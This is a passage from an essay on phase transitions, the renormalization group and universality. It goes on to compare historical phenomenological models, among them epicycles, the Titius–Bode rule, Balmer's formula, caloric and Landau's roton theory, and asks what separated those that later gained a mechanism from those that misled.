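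Kadanoff suggested an explanation in 1966. He grouped the arrows of an Ising model into blocks and replaced each block with a single arrow. If the fluctuations are much larger than a block, the coarser grid should behave like the original at a slightly different temperature and field. In 1971 Kenneth Wilson turned this idea into a method of calculation called the renormalization group. Physicists average over the smallest details, shrink the picture so that the new grid has the old spacing, and calculate the new coupling constants. They then repeat these steps and follow how the constants change.

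For a chain of Ising arrows the step is exact. Let K = J/kT be the strength of the coupling compared with heat. The probability of an arrangement is proportional to a product of factors e^(Kss′), one for each pair of neighbours s and s′, each of which is +1 or −1. Take an arrow s with neighbours s₁ and s₂ and add up its two possibilities:

e^(K(s₁ + s₂)) + e^(−K(s₁ + s₂)).

The sum is 2 cosh 2K if the two neighbours agree and 2 if they disagree. A direct coupling K′ between s₁ and s₂, with a factor Ae^(K′s₁s₂), has the same effect if Ae^(K′) = 2 cosh 2K and Ae^(−K′) = 2. Dividing one equation by the other gives

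K′ = ½ ln cosh 2K.

Removing every second arrow in this way leaves a chain with half as many arrows and the coupling K′. If K starts at 1, successive steps give 0.66, 0.35, 0.11 and 0.013. Any finite K ends up near zero, so distant arrows are independent. The coupling survives only at absolute zero, where K is infinite, so a chain has no transition.

A value that the step leaves unchanged is a fixed point. The chain has two, zero and infinity. On a square grid the sum also creates couplings between more distant arrows, and exact bookkeeping becomes impossible. Alexander Migdal and Kadanoff found a crude shortcut in the 1970s: before removing arrows, shift half of the bonds onto their neighbours, which doubles the strength of those that remain. The chain formula with 2K in place of K then gives

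K′ = ½ ln cosh 4K.

This has a third fixed point, at K = 0.305. A coupling that starts at K = 0.30 shrinks to zero, and one that starts at K = 0.31 grows without limit, so the grid has a transition at T = 3.3 J/k. Onsager's exact value is 2.3 J/k, and Weiss's approximation gives 4 J/k.

The exponent ν follows from what happens near the fixed point. Each step multiplies the distance from it by 1.68 and halves the correlation length in units of the grid spacing. The correlation length is therefore proportional to t^(−ν), with

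ν = ln 2 / ln 1.68 = 1.34.

The exact exponent is 1, and Landau's theory gives 1/2. The shortcut gives too high a value, but it shows where an exponent comes from. The result doesn't depend on J, only on how the formula behaves near its fixed point. The shortcut also resolves an old worry about Landau's theory, whether smooth functions can produce singular behaviour. Each step is smooth, and the singularity arises because a grid exactly at its critical point never leaves the fixed point, however many steps one takes.

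### From one half to one third

In 1972 Wilson and Michael Fisher applied the method to Landau's own free energy, including the gradient term. They did not look for the single best η. They gave every possible pattern of η a probability proportional to e^(−F/kT) and averaged over the shortest ripples first. The averaging changes the coefficients. Write u for the coefficient of η⁴ in convenient units, r for the distance of the η² coefficient from its critical value, and ε for 4 − d. When the length scale increases by a small fraction δ, then to lowest order

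u changes by (εu − 3u²)δ, and r changes by (2 − u)rδ.

The terms with ε and 2 come from the rescaling, and the others from the ripples. Above four dimensions ε is negative and u shrinks to zero. The fluctuations at different wavelengths then no longer affect one another, and Landau's exponents hold, in agreement with Ginzburg's criterion. Below four dimensions u settles at ε/3. With that value r grows as the power 2 − ε/3 of the length scale, so

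ν = 1/(2 − ε/3) ≈ 1/2 + ε/12.

To this order η falls as the power 1 − ε/2 of the length scale, and multiplying the two gives

β ≈ 1/2 − ε/6.

In three dimensions ε is 1 and β is 1/3.

The calculation assumes that ε is small, but in three dimensions ε is 1, which is not obviously small. Adding more powers of ε is not enough, because the series eventually diverges, so physicists use special methods to sum it. There is good evidence that these methods work. In *Benchmarking the Ising Universality Class in 3 ≤ d < 4 dimensions*, Bonanno, Cappelli and colleagues (2022) calculated the exponents by a different method across the range from three to four dimensions, to about one part in a thousand, and found very good overall agreement with the summed series.

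That other method, the conformal bootstrap, calculates the exponents from assumptions about symmetry and consistency, as Rychkov (2020) explains in *3D Ising Model*. Physicists assume that a system at its critical point looks the same at every magnification, and also under transformations that change the magnification from place to place while preserving angles. They also assume the up–down symmetry, and that exactly two quantities have to be tuned to reach the critical point. The same correlation between four points can be calculated in several ways, and the results have to agree. Almost every choice of exponents leads to a contradiction, and the remaining choices lie in a tiny region. Chang, Dommes and colleagues (2024), in *Bootstrapping the 3d Ising Stress Tensor*, made this region about fifty times smaller by adding further consistency conditions. Their values, ν = 0.629971 and β = 0.3264,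 are the most precise in the theory of phase transitions, and the calculation uses no atoms, Landau polynomial or Hamiltonian (the formula for the energy of the arrows). Rychkov adds that mathematicians have not yet derived the bootstrap's assumptions from the lattice model, and that the renormalization group also lacks a full mathematical justification.

### Why carbon dioxide behaves like a magnet

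Physicists call a constant relevant if its distance from the fixed-point value grows with each step, and irrelevant if it shrinks. For the Ising model in three dimensions, only temperature and magnetic field are relevant. A fluid also has two relevant constants, which are combinations of temperature and pressure. The shape of the grid and a weak extra coupling between second neighbours are irrelevant. J. Hubbard and Peter Schofield showed in 1972 that the lack of an exact symmetry between liquid and vapour is irrelevant too. After enough averaging, the descriptions of carbon dioxide and a suitable magnet become the same, so their exponents are the same. This is called universality, and the systems that end at a given fixed point form a universality class.

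For short-range forces, the class depends on the number of dimensions and the number of components n of the order parameter. Levelt Sengers and colleagues give β as 0.325 for n = 1, 0.346 for n = 2 (arrows that can turn in a plane) and 0.365 for n = 3 (arrows that can turn in any direction). These values are close enough that people can confuse the classes. Batterman, using values from 1971, puts ordinary fluids, with β = 0.35, in the same class as superfluid helium, with 0.359. But the order parameter of superfluid helium has a magnitude and a phase, so n is 2, and Guenter Ahlers's measurements of other exponents fit that class.

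The value 0.35 had turned up repeatedly for ordinary fluids since 1900, and it fitted data within 5% of the critical temperature, Tc, very well, but theory put fluids in the class with 0.325. An irrelevant constant takes many steps to fade, so it still affects measurements made too far from Tc. Franz Wegner had worked out the form of the resulting corrections in 1972. Measuring closer to Tc was hard because a fluid near its critical point is so compressible that it is noticeably denser at the bottom of its container than at the top. Within about 0.01% of Tc, an ordinary measurement averages over many different densities.

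Hocken and Moldover (1976), in *Ising critical exponents in real fluids*, used the variation of density with height, which had been an obstacle, to make their measurements. They shone light through a thin cell of fluid. The rays bend in proportion to the density gradient, and the resulting interference pattern shows the density at each height. Since the pressure at each height follows from the weight of the fluid above, one pattern gives a series of densities and pressures. A seven-layer thermostat kept the temperature stable to within 20 millionths of a degree, in some runs for months. Xenon, carbon dioxide and sulphur hexafluoride gave β between 0.321 and 0.328, and deliberately contaminating a sample made no difference.

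Sandra Greer avoided the problem by choosing two liquids of nearly equal density, isobutyric acid and water, which become fully miscible at a critical temperature. She weighed a magnetically levitated buoy in each layer and found an exponent of 0.328. Magnets were harder to test than fluids. Impurities and strains blur the transition, and many magnets slightly favour certain directions, so their exponents shift from one class's values to another's as the temperature approaches Tc.

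Wilson's method gives a better reason than Landau had for ignoring mechanisms. Landau dropped the higher powers of η because η is small near Tc. Wilson showed that repeated averaging removes nearly everything that distinguishes one material from another, and what remains depends on symmetry and dimension. Landau accounted correctly for symmetry but missed the effect of dimension. The atomic details still determine Tc and the size of each effect, so he had to fit those values. Batterman quotes Fisher, who says that a physicist proposing an order parameter admits, "I may not understand the microscopic phenomena at all". The physicist assumes only that a microscopic level exists and has certain general properties.

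Universality also makes mechanisms harder to identify. So many different forces lead to β = 0.326 that measuring it rules out almost none of them, whereas the charge of 2e had pointed to electron pairs.

### Is this an explanation without a mechanism?

The philosopher Carl Craver has argued, mostly about neuroscience, that a model explains a phenomenon only to the extent that its variables correspond to the parts of a mechanism and what those parts do. A model that only fits data and predicts describes the phenomenon without explaining it. On this view, BCS theory explains superconductivity, but Landau's formula explains nothing about iron.

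Craver's standard works well for a single substance. Carbon dioxide has a critical point because its molecules attract one another at short distances, and a good enough simulation of the molecules would give its critical temperature, 31 °C. In a magnet, quantum mechanical forces align the electrons' spins and determine its Tc. But complete simulations of both would give β = 0.326 without explaining why the values agree. Batterman makes the same point about rainbows. The sizes and shapes of the raindrops can explain each rainbow, but not why rainbows look alike when the drops differ.

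Batterman and Rice (2014), in *Minimal Model Explanations*, conclude that the Ising model explains the behaviour of fluids because physicists can show that the details distinguishing it from a fluid are irrelevant, not because it shares features with fluids. In their view, a proper explanation must show why the shared features are necessary for the behaviour, why the other details do not matter, and why such different systems share those features.

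One of the three objections in Lange's *On "Minimal Model Explanations"* (2015) is that if belonging to the same class lets the Ising model explain carbon dioxide, then carbon dioxide should equally explain the Ising model, yet scientists never explain a simple model by a messy real system. *Marc Lange on Minimal Model Explanations*, a defence of Batterman and Rice, replies that neither system explains the other, and that what needs explaining is the pattern they share. This seems right for the fluid and the magnet. Physicists do sometimes reason from the fluid to the model. For example, Rychkov infers that the Ising model has only two relevant quantities from the experimental fact that one reaches a fluid's critical point by adjusting two parameters. But that fact is evidence about the model, not the reason the model behaves as it does.

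Lange's second objection is that flowing to the same fixed point is itself a common feature, so the account becomes the kind of common-feature explanation it was meant to replace. He has a good case here, because carbon dioxide and the magnet both have three dimensions, a one-component order parameter and short-range forces, and physicists cite these features when asked why β is the same.

He also denies that an explanation by common features has to explain why the features are common, since every explanation leaves some further question open. The history of the exponent is evidence against his view. Landau's theory, with its gradient term, can describe a three-dimensional system with a one-component order parameter and short-range forces. It then includes every feature on the list but still gives an exponent of 1/2, so the correct exponent can't be derived from the list alone. Deriving it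 also requires knowing how fluctuations behave at all scales between the atoms and the correlation length, and the calculation that shows this also shows which details don't matter.

The renormalization group still relies on interactions between parts. Its first step for the chain of arrows used only the energy of neighbouring pairs. Franklin argues in *Universality Reduced* that its key assumption, that a system at its critical point looks the same on all scales, can be explained in lower-level terms. But blocks and fixed points are not parts of carbon dioxide, and physicists do the repeated averaging on paper. Even under the thin definition of a mechanism, as parts and whatever they do to one another, the renormalization group is better described as an argument about a large family of mechanisms. It explains a fact about the family that no description of a single member could explain, so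 Craver's requirement is too strict as a rule for all of physics.

Universality by itself is not unusual. Morita, in *Universality as Presupposed and Recovered Simplicity*, points out that the ideal gas law also holds for very different gases. That law is simple because the model leaves out the forces between molecules from the start. At a critical point those forces are essential, yet a simple law still emerges.

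### Phases with no local order parameter

Everything so far has relied on an order parameter that one can measure at each point of a material, but some phases have none. In 1971 Wegner studied a cubic grid with an arrow, up or down, on each link between neighbouring corners. The energy of each small square depends on the product of its four arrows. Flipping all six arrows that meet at a corner changes two arrows in every square that touches that corner, so the products stay the same. Since this flip doesn't change the energy and involves only six arrows, heat can always cause it. The average of any single arrow is therefore zero at every temperature, which means there is no order by Landau's criterion.

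Wegner showed that the model has a phase transition even without Landau's order parameter, by converting it exactly into the ordinary three-dimensional Ising model. Its specific heat therefore has the same critical exponent, so universality still holds. To tell the phases apart, one must multiply the arrows along a large closed loop. As the loop grows, the average of this product falls exponentially with the loop's perimeter in the cold phase and with the enclosed area in the hot phase.

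A flat grid of arrows that can turn freely in the plane is another case. Heat destroys its magnetization at any temperature above zero, as David Mermin and Herbert Wagner proved in 1966 for a broad group of two-dimensional magnets. Vadim Berezinskii in Moscow and, independently, John Michael Kosterlitz and David Thouless in Birmingham found that it still has a transition, in which vortices break free. In a vortex the arrows turn once around as one walks around its centre. On a grid of width L and spacing a, a vortex costs an energy of πJ ln(L/a). It can sit in about (L/a)² places, so its entropy is 2k ln(L/a), and F = E − TS gives

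F = (πJ − 2kT) ln(L/a).

Below T = πJ/2k, or about 1.6 J/k, a single vortex raises the free energy, so vortices occur only in tightly bound pairs that turn in opposite directions. Above that temperature, vortices spread through the grid. In simulations, the transition occurs near 0.9 J/k, because bound pairs and ordinary ripples already weaken the alignment. The symmetry is the same on both sides of the transition, but the correlation between two arrows falls as a power of the distance between them below it and exponentially above it. Thin films of superfluid helium behave this way, and in 1978 David Bishop and John Reppy measured the sudden loss of superfluidity that the theory predicts.

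The quantum Hall effect showed that an entire series of phases can share one symmetry. In 1980 Klaus von Klitzing measured the sideways voltage in a thin layer of electrons at very low temperature and in a strong magnetic field. As he varied the number of electrons, the ratio of current to sideways voltage stayed fixed at a whole multiple of e²/h, where e is the electron's charge and h is Planck's constant, and then jumped to the next multiple. Each of these constant values marks a separate phase with the same symmetry as its neighbours. Two years later Thouless and three colleagues traced the whole number to the way the electrons' wave functions twist over the full range of their momenta, and no measurement at a single point in the layer can reveal that number.

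Landau thought that symmetry was enough to tell the phases of matter apart, but it is not enough for systems such as quantum Hall phases. Choosing a different order parameter η does not fix his expansion, because η must be able to grow gradually from zero, and the whole numbers that distinguish these phases cannot. Physicists have effective theories of quantum Hall phases that use few constants and do not describe individual electrons, but some of those constants must be whole numbers, so fitting them to data leaves no room for small errors.

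## Which other useful models gained a mechanism, and which misled?

Physicists found a mechanism for superconductivity seven years after Ginzburg and Landau published their equations, and the equations needed almost no change. Many useful models have had less straightforward histories. This section compares seven models of planets, hydrogen and heat, which had very different outcomes.

### Planets: circles, ellipses and a doubling rule

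Mars usually drifts eastward against the stars, but about every two years it stops, moves backwards for some ten weeks and then drifts eastward again. Around 150 AD, Claudius Ptolemy in Alexandria reproduced this motion with two circles. The planet moves around a small circle, the epicycle, whose centre moves around a large one, the deferent. With some refinements, the model needed about half a dozen fitted numbers for each planet. Astronomers used it for more than a thousand years.

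Ptolemy's model worked because an astronomer on a moving Earth sees the planet's motion minus the Earth's. Both bodies travel around the Sun in near-circles, so the difference is a combination of two near-circles. For Mars, the deferent represents the orbit of Mars and the epicycle represents the Earth's orbit. Ptolemy gave the epicycle of Mars a radius of 39.5 and the deferent a radius of 60, a ratio of 0.658. The actual ratio of the Earth's orbit to that of Mars is 0.656. One clue to the Earth's role was that Mars, Jupiter and Saturn all had to move around their epicycles exactly in step with the Sun, which nothing in the model explained.

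Many arrangements of circles give the same directions for the planets, so directions alone could not show that the Earth was the wrong centre. That took other kinds of data, such as the phases of Venus. Galileo saw Venus go through a full set of phases in 1610, but in Ptolemy's arrangement it always stays between the Earth and the Sun and can never look more than half lit.

Johannes Kepler met the same problem with Mars. He first fitted a circular orbit that matched Tycho Brahe's measured directions to about 2 arcminutes, but it gave the wrong distances. When he corrected the distances, the directions were off by up to 8 arcminutes, a quarter of the Moon's width, and he gave up circles. According to the laws he published in 1609 and 1619, planets move on ellipses with the Sun at one focus, and the line from the Sun to a planet sweeps out equal areas in equal times. The third law relates a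 planet's period T to its average distance a:

T² = a³,

with T in years and a in astronomical units (AU), the distance from the Earth to the Sun. For Jupiter, at 5.2029 AU, this gives 11.868 years. The actual period is 11.862 years, about two days shorter.

Kepler thought that the rotating Sun pushed the planets along with a force resembling magnetism, which was wrong. Isaac Newton derived the laws in 1687 from an attraction between masses. On a circular orbit the attraction GM/a² has to supply the acceleration 4π²a/T², so

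T² = 4π²a³/GM.

The constant in Kepler's third law thus depends on the central mass M. Kepler knew that Jupiter's moons follow the same law with a different constant, and Newton's formula lets us calculate Jupiter's mass from that constant. Jupiter's moon Callisto orbits at 0.01259 AU in 0.0457 years, so a³/T² is 0.000955, and Jupiter has about 1/1,047 of the Sun's mass. Since Jupiter also pulls on the Sun, M in the formula for Jupiter's own orbit should be the sum of both masses, which shortens the predicted period by the missing two days.

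The Transmitter's *Can AI do neuroscience without understanding?* argues that predictions barely improved when Newton's theory replaced epicycles, and that the gain was compression, since one law covered orbits, tides and falling apples. The point about compression is fair, but the claim about predictions leaves out Kepler, whose tables of 1627 reduced the errors for Mars from several degrees to a small fraction of a degree. Most of the gain in accuracy came from a better phenomenological model, before anyone knew the mechanism.

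In 1766 Johann Titius noticed a pattern in the planets' distances from the Sun, and Johann Bode publicized it from 1772. The rule is

a = 0.4 + 0.3 × 2ⁿ,

with n = 0 for Venus, 1 for the Earth and so on. The distances for the later discoveries are those in *On Bode's law*.

| Body | n | Rule (AU) | Actual (AU) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mercury | −∞ | 0.4 | 0.39 |
| Venus | 0 | 0.7 | 0.72 |
| Earth | 1 | 1.0 | 1.00 |
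| Mars | 2 | 1.6 | 1.52 |
| Ceres (found 1801) | 3 | 2.8 | 2.77 |
| Jupiter | 4 | 5.2 | 5.20 |
| Saturn | 5 | 10.0 | 9.54 |
| Uranus (found 1781) | 6 | 19.6 | 19.2 |
| Neptune (found 1846) | 7 | 38.8 | 30.1 |
| Pluto (found 1930) | 8 | 77.2 | 39.5 |

Titius had six planets and three adjustable numbers. He also needed an empty place between Mars and Jupiter and a special value of n for Mercury, since the regular next step, n = −1, gives 0.55. Astronomers then discovered two new bodies within about 2% of the predicted distances. *The contrivance of Neptune* (2016) recounts that this turned the rule from a curiosity into a working tool. Urbain Le Verrier and John Couch Adams used it in the 1840s to help locate an unseen planet from its pull on Uranus. A light planet nearby and a heavy one farther out have similar effects, so they took a starting distance from the rule. Le Verrier's final orbit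 was about 6 AU too wide and his planet twice as heavy as Neptune, but the direction was right to within a degree. The rule helped astronomers find Neptune, although the planet's actual distance refuted it.

*The complex planetary synchronization structure of the solar system* (2014) keeps the Titius-Bode rule by counting Neptune as the only exception, which works only if Pluto takes Neptune's place in the sequence. Hayes and Tremaine (1998), in *Fitting random stable solar systems to Titius-Bode laws*, tested whether such a fit is unusual. They placed planets at random, threw out systems whose planets were too close together to be stable, and fitted rules of the same type to the rest. These systems fitted about as well as ours does, because stable systems tend to have regular spacing. The Solar System did better only when they allowed the exceptions that people had invented for it, such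 as a gap and a few ignored planets.

Even if the regularity is more than that, it reveals little about how planets formed. François Graner and Bérengère Dubrulle showed in 1994 that rules of this type can arise in any collapsing cloud that looks the same in all directions around its axis and on all scales. As with critical exponents, many mechanisms would give the same result.

### Hydrogen: a formula that outlived two atoms

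Hot hydrogen emits visible light at four sharp wavelengths, called spectral lines. In 1871 the physicist George Johnstone Stoney noticed that the frequencies of three of these lines are in the ratio 20 : 27 : 32. He took them for overtones of a single vibration, like those of a violin string. The ratios are extremely accurate, but the fourth line did not fit. Ten years later Arthur Schuster checked the spectra of several elements and found simple ratios no more often than chance would produce them.

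Johann Jakob Balmer, a mathematics teacher in Basel, found a formula for all four lines in 1885. He noticed that their wavelengths are 9/5, 4/3, 25/21 and 9/8 of 364.56 nanometres. Multiplying the top and bottom of the second and fourth fractions by 4 reveals the pattern: 9/5, 16/12, 25/21, 36/32. The numerators are squares, and each denominator is smaller by 4, so

λ = 364.56 nm × m²/(m² − 4), with m = 3, 4, 5, 6.

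For the red line, m = 3 gives 9/5 × 364.56 = 656.208 nanometres. Anders Ångström had measured 656.210. Redžić (2024), in *A path to Balmer's formula*, notes that Balmer never revealed how he arrived at it. (Stoney's ratios follow from it exactly, although his explanation does not.)

The formula also gave a fifth line at 396.965 nanometres. Balmer knew of no such line and thought the formula might not hold that far. A colleague then told him that other observers had already measured this line and several more in the ultraviolet, and all of them came close. His guess about further series was less successful. He proposed replacing the 4 by the square of another whole number, n, while keeping the same constant. For n = 3 the first line would then be at 833 nanometres. Friedrich Paschen found it at 1,875 in 1908. The constant has to change with n too, and the correct pattern for the frequencies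 is

ν = R(1/n² − 1/m²).

Balmer's constant of 364.56 nanometres corresponds to R = 3.29 × 10¹⁵ per second. Walther Ritz had suspected Paschen's series before Paschen observed it, so spectroscopists corrected Balmer's extension without knowing the structure of the atom.

In *On the Constitution of Atoms and Molecules* (1913), Niels Bohr calculated R from the properties of the electron. In his model of hydrogen one electron of mass m and charge e circles a heavy nucleus. In the units Bohr used, the attraction e²/r² has to equal mv²/r. Bohr added an assumption that contradicted the physics of his time, that the electron can stay on certain orbits without radiating. He showed that it amounts to allowing only whole multiples of h/2π for the angular momentum mvr, where h is Planck's constant. Dividing mv²r = e² by mvr = nh/2π gives a speed of v = 2πe²/nh. The energy needed to remove the electron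 equals its kinetic energy,

W = ½mv² = 2π²me⁴/n²h².

When the electron drops from one orbit to another, it emits the difference as light of frequency ν, with energy hν. The result is the pattern above, with

R = 2π²me⁴/h³.

The best values for e, m and h in 1913 gave 3.1 × 10¹⁵, 6% below the spectroscopic value and within the experimental uncertainty. For very large orbits, the light must have the same frequency as the electron's motion, as in ordinary electrodynamics. This condition alone determines the numerical factor, so it could not be adjusted to fit the data either.

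Balmer's formula seems to have played no part in Bohr's early work on his atomic model. Baily (2012), in *Early Atomic Models*, quotes Bohr's recollection that he looked it up only after a colleague asked how his theory accounted for spectra. In January 1913 Bohr told Ernest Rutherford that he was not calculating spectral frequencies, but by March he had derived the formula.

Bohr also used the model to reassign some spectral lines. Edward Pickering had seen a series in the star Zeta Puppis that fitted Balmer's formula with half-integers, and astronomers attributed it to hydrogen. Bohr attributed it to helium atoms that had lost one electron, whose nuclear charge of 2e makes R four times as large. Alfred Fowler objected that the measured ratio was 4.0016. Bohr replied that he had treated the nucleus as immovable. A helium nucleus is heavier than a hydrogen nucleus and moves less, and with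 this correction he got 4.00163. Einstein responded, "The theory of Bohr must then be right", and *The Spectrum of He+ as a Proving Ground for Bohr's Model* (2024) describes how deeply the ratio impressed others as well. Within thirteen years quantum mechanics had replaced the orbits but left the formula unchanged.

By then Arnold Sommerfeld had taken the orbits further. Albert Michelson and Edward Morley had found in 1887 that the red hydrogen line is really two lines, about one part in 40,000 apart. In 1916 Sommerfeld allowed elliptical orbits and applied relativity, so that the electron's mass grows as it speeds past the nucleus. A second whole number k, from 1 to n, describes the shape of the ellipse. To a good approximation the energies are

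E = −(hR/n²) [1 + (α²/n²)(n/k − 3/4)],

where α, about 1/137, is a combination of e, h and the speed of light. For n = 2 the levels with k = 1 and k = 2 differ by 4.5 × 10⁻⁵ electronvolts, which splits the red line by 0.016 nanometres, as observed. Sommerfeld's full formula also described the fine structure of ionized helium.

Electrons do not follow ellipses, and Sommerfeld did not know that they have spin, an intrinsic angular momentum that physicists now consider essential to the splitting. Yet solving Paul Dirac's relativistic quantum equation in 1928 gave exactly Sommerfeld's formula. Suslov (2024), in *The "Sommerfeld Puzzle" and Its Extensions*, recalls that Heisenberg called this a miracle and Erwin Schrödinger called it an accident. Ralph Kronig called it "perhaps the most remarkable numerical coincidence in the history of physics".

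The coincidence arises because two changes to k in the formula cancel. Quantum mechanics without spin replaces k by a whole number plus ½. For n = 2, k takes the values ½ and 3/2, so n/k is 4 or 4/3 instead of 2 or 1. The splitting is then 8/3 of the correct value, as *Old Quantum Mechanics by Bohr and Sommerfeld from a Modern Perspective* (2025) also reports, which is a worse prediction than the original formula gives. Adding spin shifts k by another half, back to whole numbers, and restores the correct splitting.

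Similarly, two errors cancelled in Drude's theory of metals. Pizzochero (2025), in *Two Wrongs Make One Right*, calculates that Drude's value for the square of the electrons' speed was about a hundred times too small and his heat capacity about a hundred times too large. Their product, which determines the ratio of thermal to electrical conductivity, was off by only a factor of two. Correcting just one of the errors would have made the ratio wrong by a factor of about a hundred.

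Both cases are awkward for scientific realism, the view that a theory's success is evidence that it is at least approximately true. Vickers (2018), in *Disarming the Ultimate Historical Challenge to Scientific Realism*, argues that Sommerfeld's success was more than luck, because his theory shared enough mathematical structure with Dirac's. He builds on work by the physicist Lawrence Biedenharn, who traced the agreement to a common symmetry. This is plausible, since the two half-steps cancel for every level, not just for one measured number. Pizzochero thinks a similar defence of Drude would be much harder, and the leftover factor of two supports his view.

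But shared structure does not make the orbits real, and physicists believed in the orbits. Vickers recounts that between 1916 and 1926 they considered six versions of the theory, which differed in the rules for which jumps between orbits occur. None matched all the measurements, even for hydrogen, but most physicists did not take the mismatches seriously. As late as February 1925, Heisenberg wrote that the hydrogen atom was in good shape.

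### Heat: a fluid that did not exist, and a curve nobody could derive

From the 1780s many scientists thought of heat as a weightless fluid, caloric, that nobody could create or destroy. Pierre-Simon Laplace used it in 1816 to correct Newton's formula for the speed of sound. Newton's √(p/ρ), where p is the pressure of the air and ρ its density, gives 280 metres per second at 0 °C, and the measured speed is 331. Laplace reasoned that compressing air sets free caloric that had been bound to its particles. In a sound wave this happens too quickly for the caloric to escape, so the air warms up and resists compression more strongly than Newton had assumed. The correct formula is

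√(γp/ρ),

where γ is the specific heat of air at constant pressure divided by that at constant volume. It is 1.4, which gives 331.

In 1824 Sadi Carnot compared a steam engine to a water mill, with caloric doing work as it falls from the hot boiler to the cold condenser. If any engine could do more work than an ideal reversible one with the same caloric, it could drive the reversible engine backwards, return all the caloric to the boiler, and still have work left over. Since that is impossible, the most work a given amount of heat can do depends only on the two temperatures. This conclusion still holds. In modern terms, an engine working between 100 °C and 20 °C can turn at most 21% of the heat into work.

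Carnot's premise that heat is conserved was wrong, because an engine converts some heat into work. The engines of his day converted only a few percent of it, so the loss was easy to overlook. Rudolf Clausius repaired the argument in 1850. Without Carnot's premise, the two coupled engines would move heat from cold to hot with no net work, and Clausius ruled that out instead.

Both results survived because Laplace and Carnot had applied caloric to processes free of friction and heat leaks, where entropy is conserved as caloric was supposed to be. In a sound wave each small portion of air keeps its entropy, and an ideal engine passes as much entropy to the condenser as it takes from the boiler. The caloric theory fails when there is friction. In 1798 Benjamin Thompson, Count Rumford, boiled water with the heat from boring a cannon, and the heat kept coming for as long as the horses turned the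 machine. That was eighteen years before Laplace's correction, so the evidence against caloric was already available when the theory had its best successes.

Landau's theory of liquid helium had the opposite history. Below 2.2 K helium flows through very narrow channels without friction. In 1941 Landau described its heat as a gas of excitations, small packets of motion that each have a momentum p and an energy ε. Some were sound waves. The others, which he called rotons, had at least an energy Δ, and *Semiclassical Mechanics of Rotons* explains that he found the two constants for their energy by fitting the liquid's specific heat. The theory predicted second sound, a wave of temperature instead of pressure, which experimenters in Moscow detected in 1944. Using better data, Landau combined the two kinds of excitation in 1947. The energy now followed a single curve that rises, falls to a dip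 and rises again, and near the dip

ε = Δ + (p − p₀)²/2μ.

The curve explains the frictionless flow. Liquid moving at speed v can slow down by creating an excitation only if ε is less than pv. The smallest value of ε/p is close to the dip and corresponds to about 60 metres per second, so a slower flow has no way to lose energy to rotons or sound. (In practice vortices usually appear at much lower speeds.)

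Landau's own derivation, from a quantum version of fluid dynamics, "was never convincing", in the words of *A Brief History of Our Understanding of BEC*. Richard Feynman gave a better one in the 1950s, starting from the atoms:

ε = ħ²k²/2mS(k), with k = p/ħ.

Here m is the mass of a helium atom. S(k) measures how strongly the atoms favour a spacing of 2π/k, and X-ray experiments can determine it. It peaks where 2π/k is near the usual distance between neighbours, and dividing by this peak produces the dip. The formula puts the bottom of the dip at about 18 K (energies divided by Boltzmann's constant), twice the true value. Feynman and Michael Cohen lowered this to about 11.5 K by including the flow of surrounding atoms back around a moving one. They also suggested measuring the curve directly, as *Universality of phonon-roton spectrum in liquids and superfluidity of He II* (2014) recounts.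 A neutron that bounces off the liquid loses a definite energy and momentum, and each pair of losses gives one point on the curve.

The neutron measurements confirmed the shape. Landau had put the bottom of the dip at 9.6 K and k = 1.95 per ångström, and modern values are about 8.6 K and 1.9. But his μ, which sets how wide the dip is, was about five times too large. He could hardly have detected this from his data, because they depended mainly on the number of rotons, which is proportional to p₀²√μ e^(−Δ/kT). The errors in Δ and μ offset each other, so at 1.2 K Landau's constants give the same number of rotons as the modern ones to within a few percent, and they could predict the heat of the liquid correctly without each being accurate.

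The mechanism is still less complete than BCS theory. *Liquid 4He* treats it as an open question what the atoms in a roton are doing.

### What separated the outcomes

| Model | Fitted constants | Success outside the original data | Years until a mechanism | What survived |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epicycles, c. 150 | About six per planet | Later planetary positions | About 1,500 | Directions, relative sizes of orbits |
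| Kepler's laws, 1609–1619 | One for all planets, plus each orbit's shape and position | Jupiter's moons | 68 | The laws, as a close approximation |
| Titius–Bode rule, 1766 | Three | Uranus, Ceres | None agreed | Roughly regular spacing |
| Caloric, 1780s | Several per substance | Speed of sound, limit on engines | About 70 | Laplace's and Carnot's results |
| Balmer's formula, 1885 | One | Ultraviolet lines | 28 | The formula |
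| Sommerfeld's formula, 1916 | None new | Ionized helium | 12 | The formula |
| Landau's helium theory, 1941 | Two, later three | Second sound, neutron data | About 13 | The curve, with corrected constants |

Having few constants helped a model last, but it did not guarantee that the model's physical picture was right. Balmer's formula used one constant to fit four spectral lines, while the Titius–Bode rule used three to fit six planets, which partly explains why only Balmer's formula lasted. Sommerfeld's model added no constants, yet the electron orbits it described do not exist.

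Predicting new data was no guarantee either. The rule correctly predicted two new distances, but it had been built on distances, and their sequence had to be fairly regular anyway. Tests of a different kind were harder to pass by luck. Ptolemy's circles failed one when Galileo observed the phases of Venus, but caloric passed two, one involving sound and the other engines.

A clearer difference is whether the constants turned out to matter elsewhere. Kepler's constant gave the mass of the central body, Balmer's followed from the charge and mass of the electron, and physicists could measure Landau's one at a time with neutrons. No one ever connected the 0.4 and 0.3 in the Titius–Bode rule with anything else. Physicists usually discover such connections late, often together with the mechanism, so the connections are of limited use for judging a new model.

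In 1906 the physicist Pierre Duhem proposed another dividing line, between the part of a theory that organizes experimental laws mathematically and the part that claims to explain them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Realism and Theory Change in Science* describes his view. When a theory is replaced, its successor keeps much of the first part and drops the second. Caloric, Sommerfeld's ellipses and Bohr's orbits fit this pattern. So do the models that later gained a mechanism, because Kepler's magnetic Sun and Landau's quantum fluid dynamics were also wrong. The models that gained a mechanism and the ones that misled are therefore less different than they seem. In most of these cases a good equation came with a wrong explanation, and how badly people were misled depended on how much they trusted the explanation.

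Ludwig Boltzmann had already pointed out that the history of discarded theories gives as much reason to distrust equations as to distrust hidden causes, unless the equations survive when the theories are discarded. The Titius–Bode rule, for example, was an equation with no proposed mechanism, and it failed.

### The formulas nobody remembers

These seven cases were picked for their variety, so even if five of them count as successes, that doesn't show how often such models succeed. The wider record is selective too, because physics courses teach Balmer's formula and not Stoney's overtones, although both fitted the measurements.

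Philosophers have argued mostly about the opposite bias, toward theories that were abandoned. In 1981 Larry Laudan listed a dozen successful theories that scientists later abandoned, caloric among them, as evidence that success is no sign of truth. Mizrahi, in *The History of Science as a Graveyard of Theories*, objects that Laudan picked his examples to make the point. Mizrahi searched two scientific dictionaries and a companion to the history of science, got 1,046 entries, and drew 40 theoretical posits at random. Scientists still accept 32, such as electrons and enzymes. They have abandoned three (the ether, absolute space and epigenesis) and are debating five.

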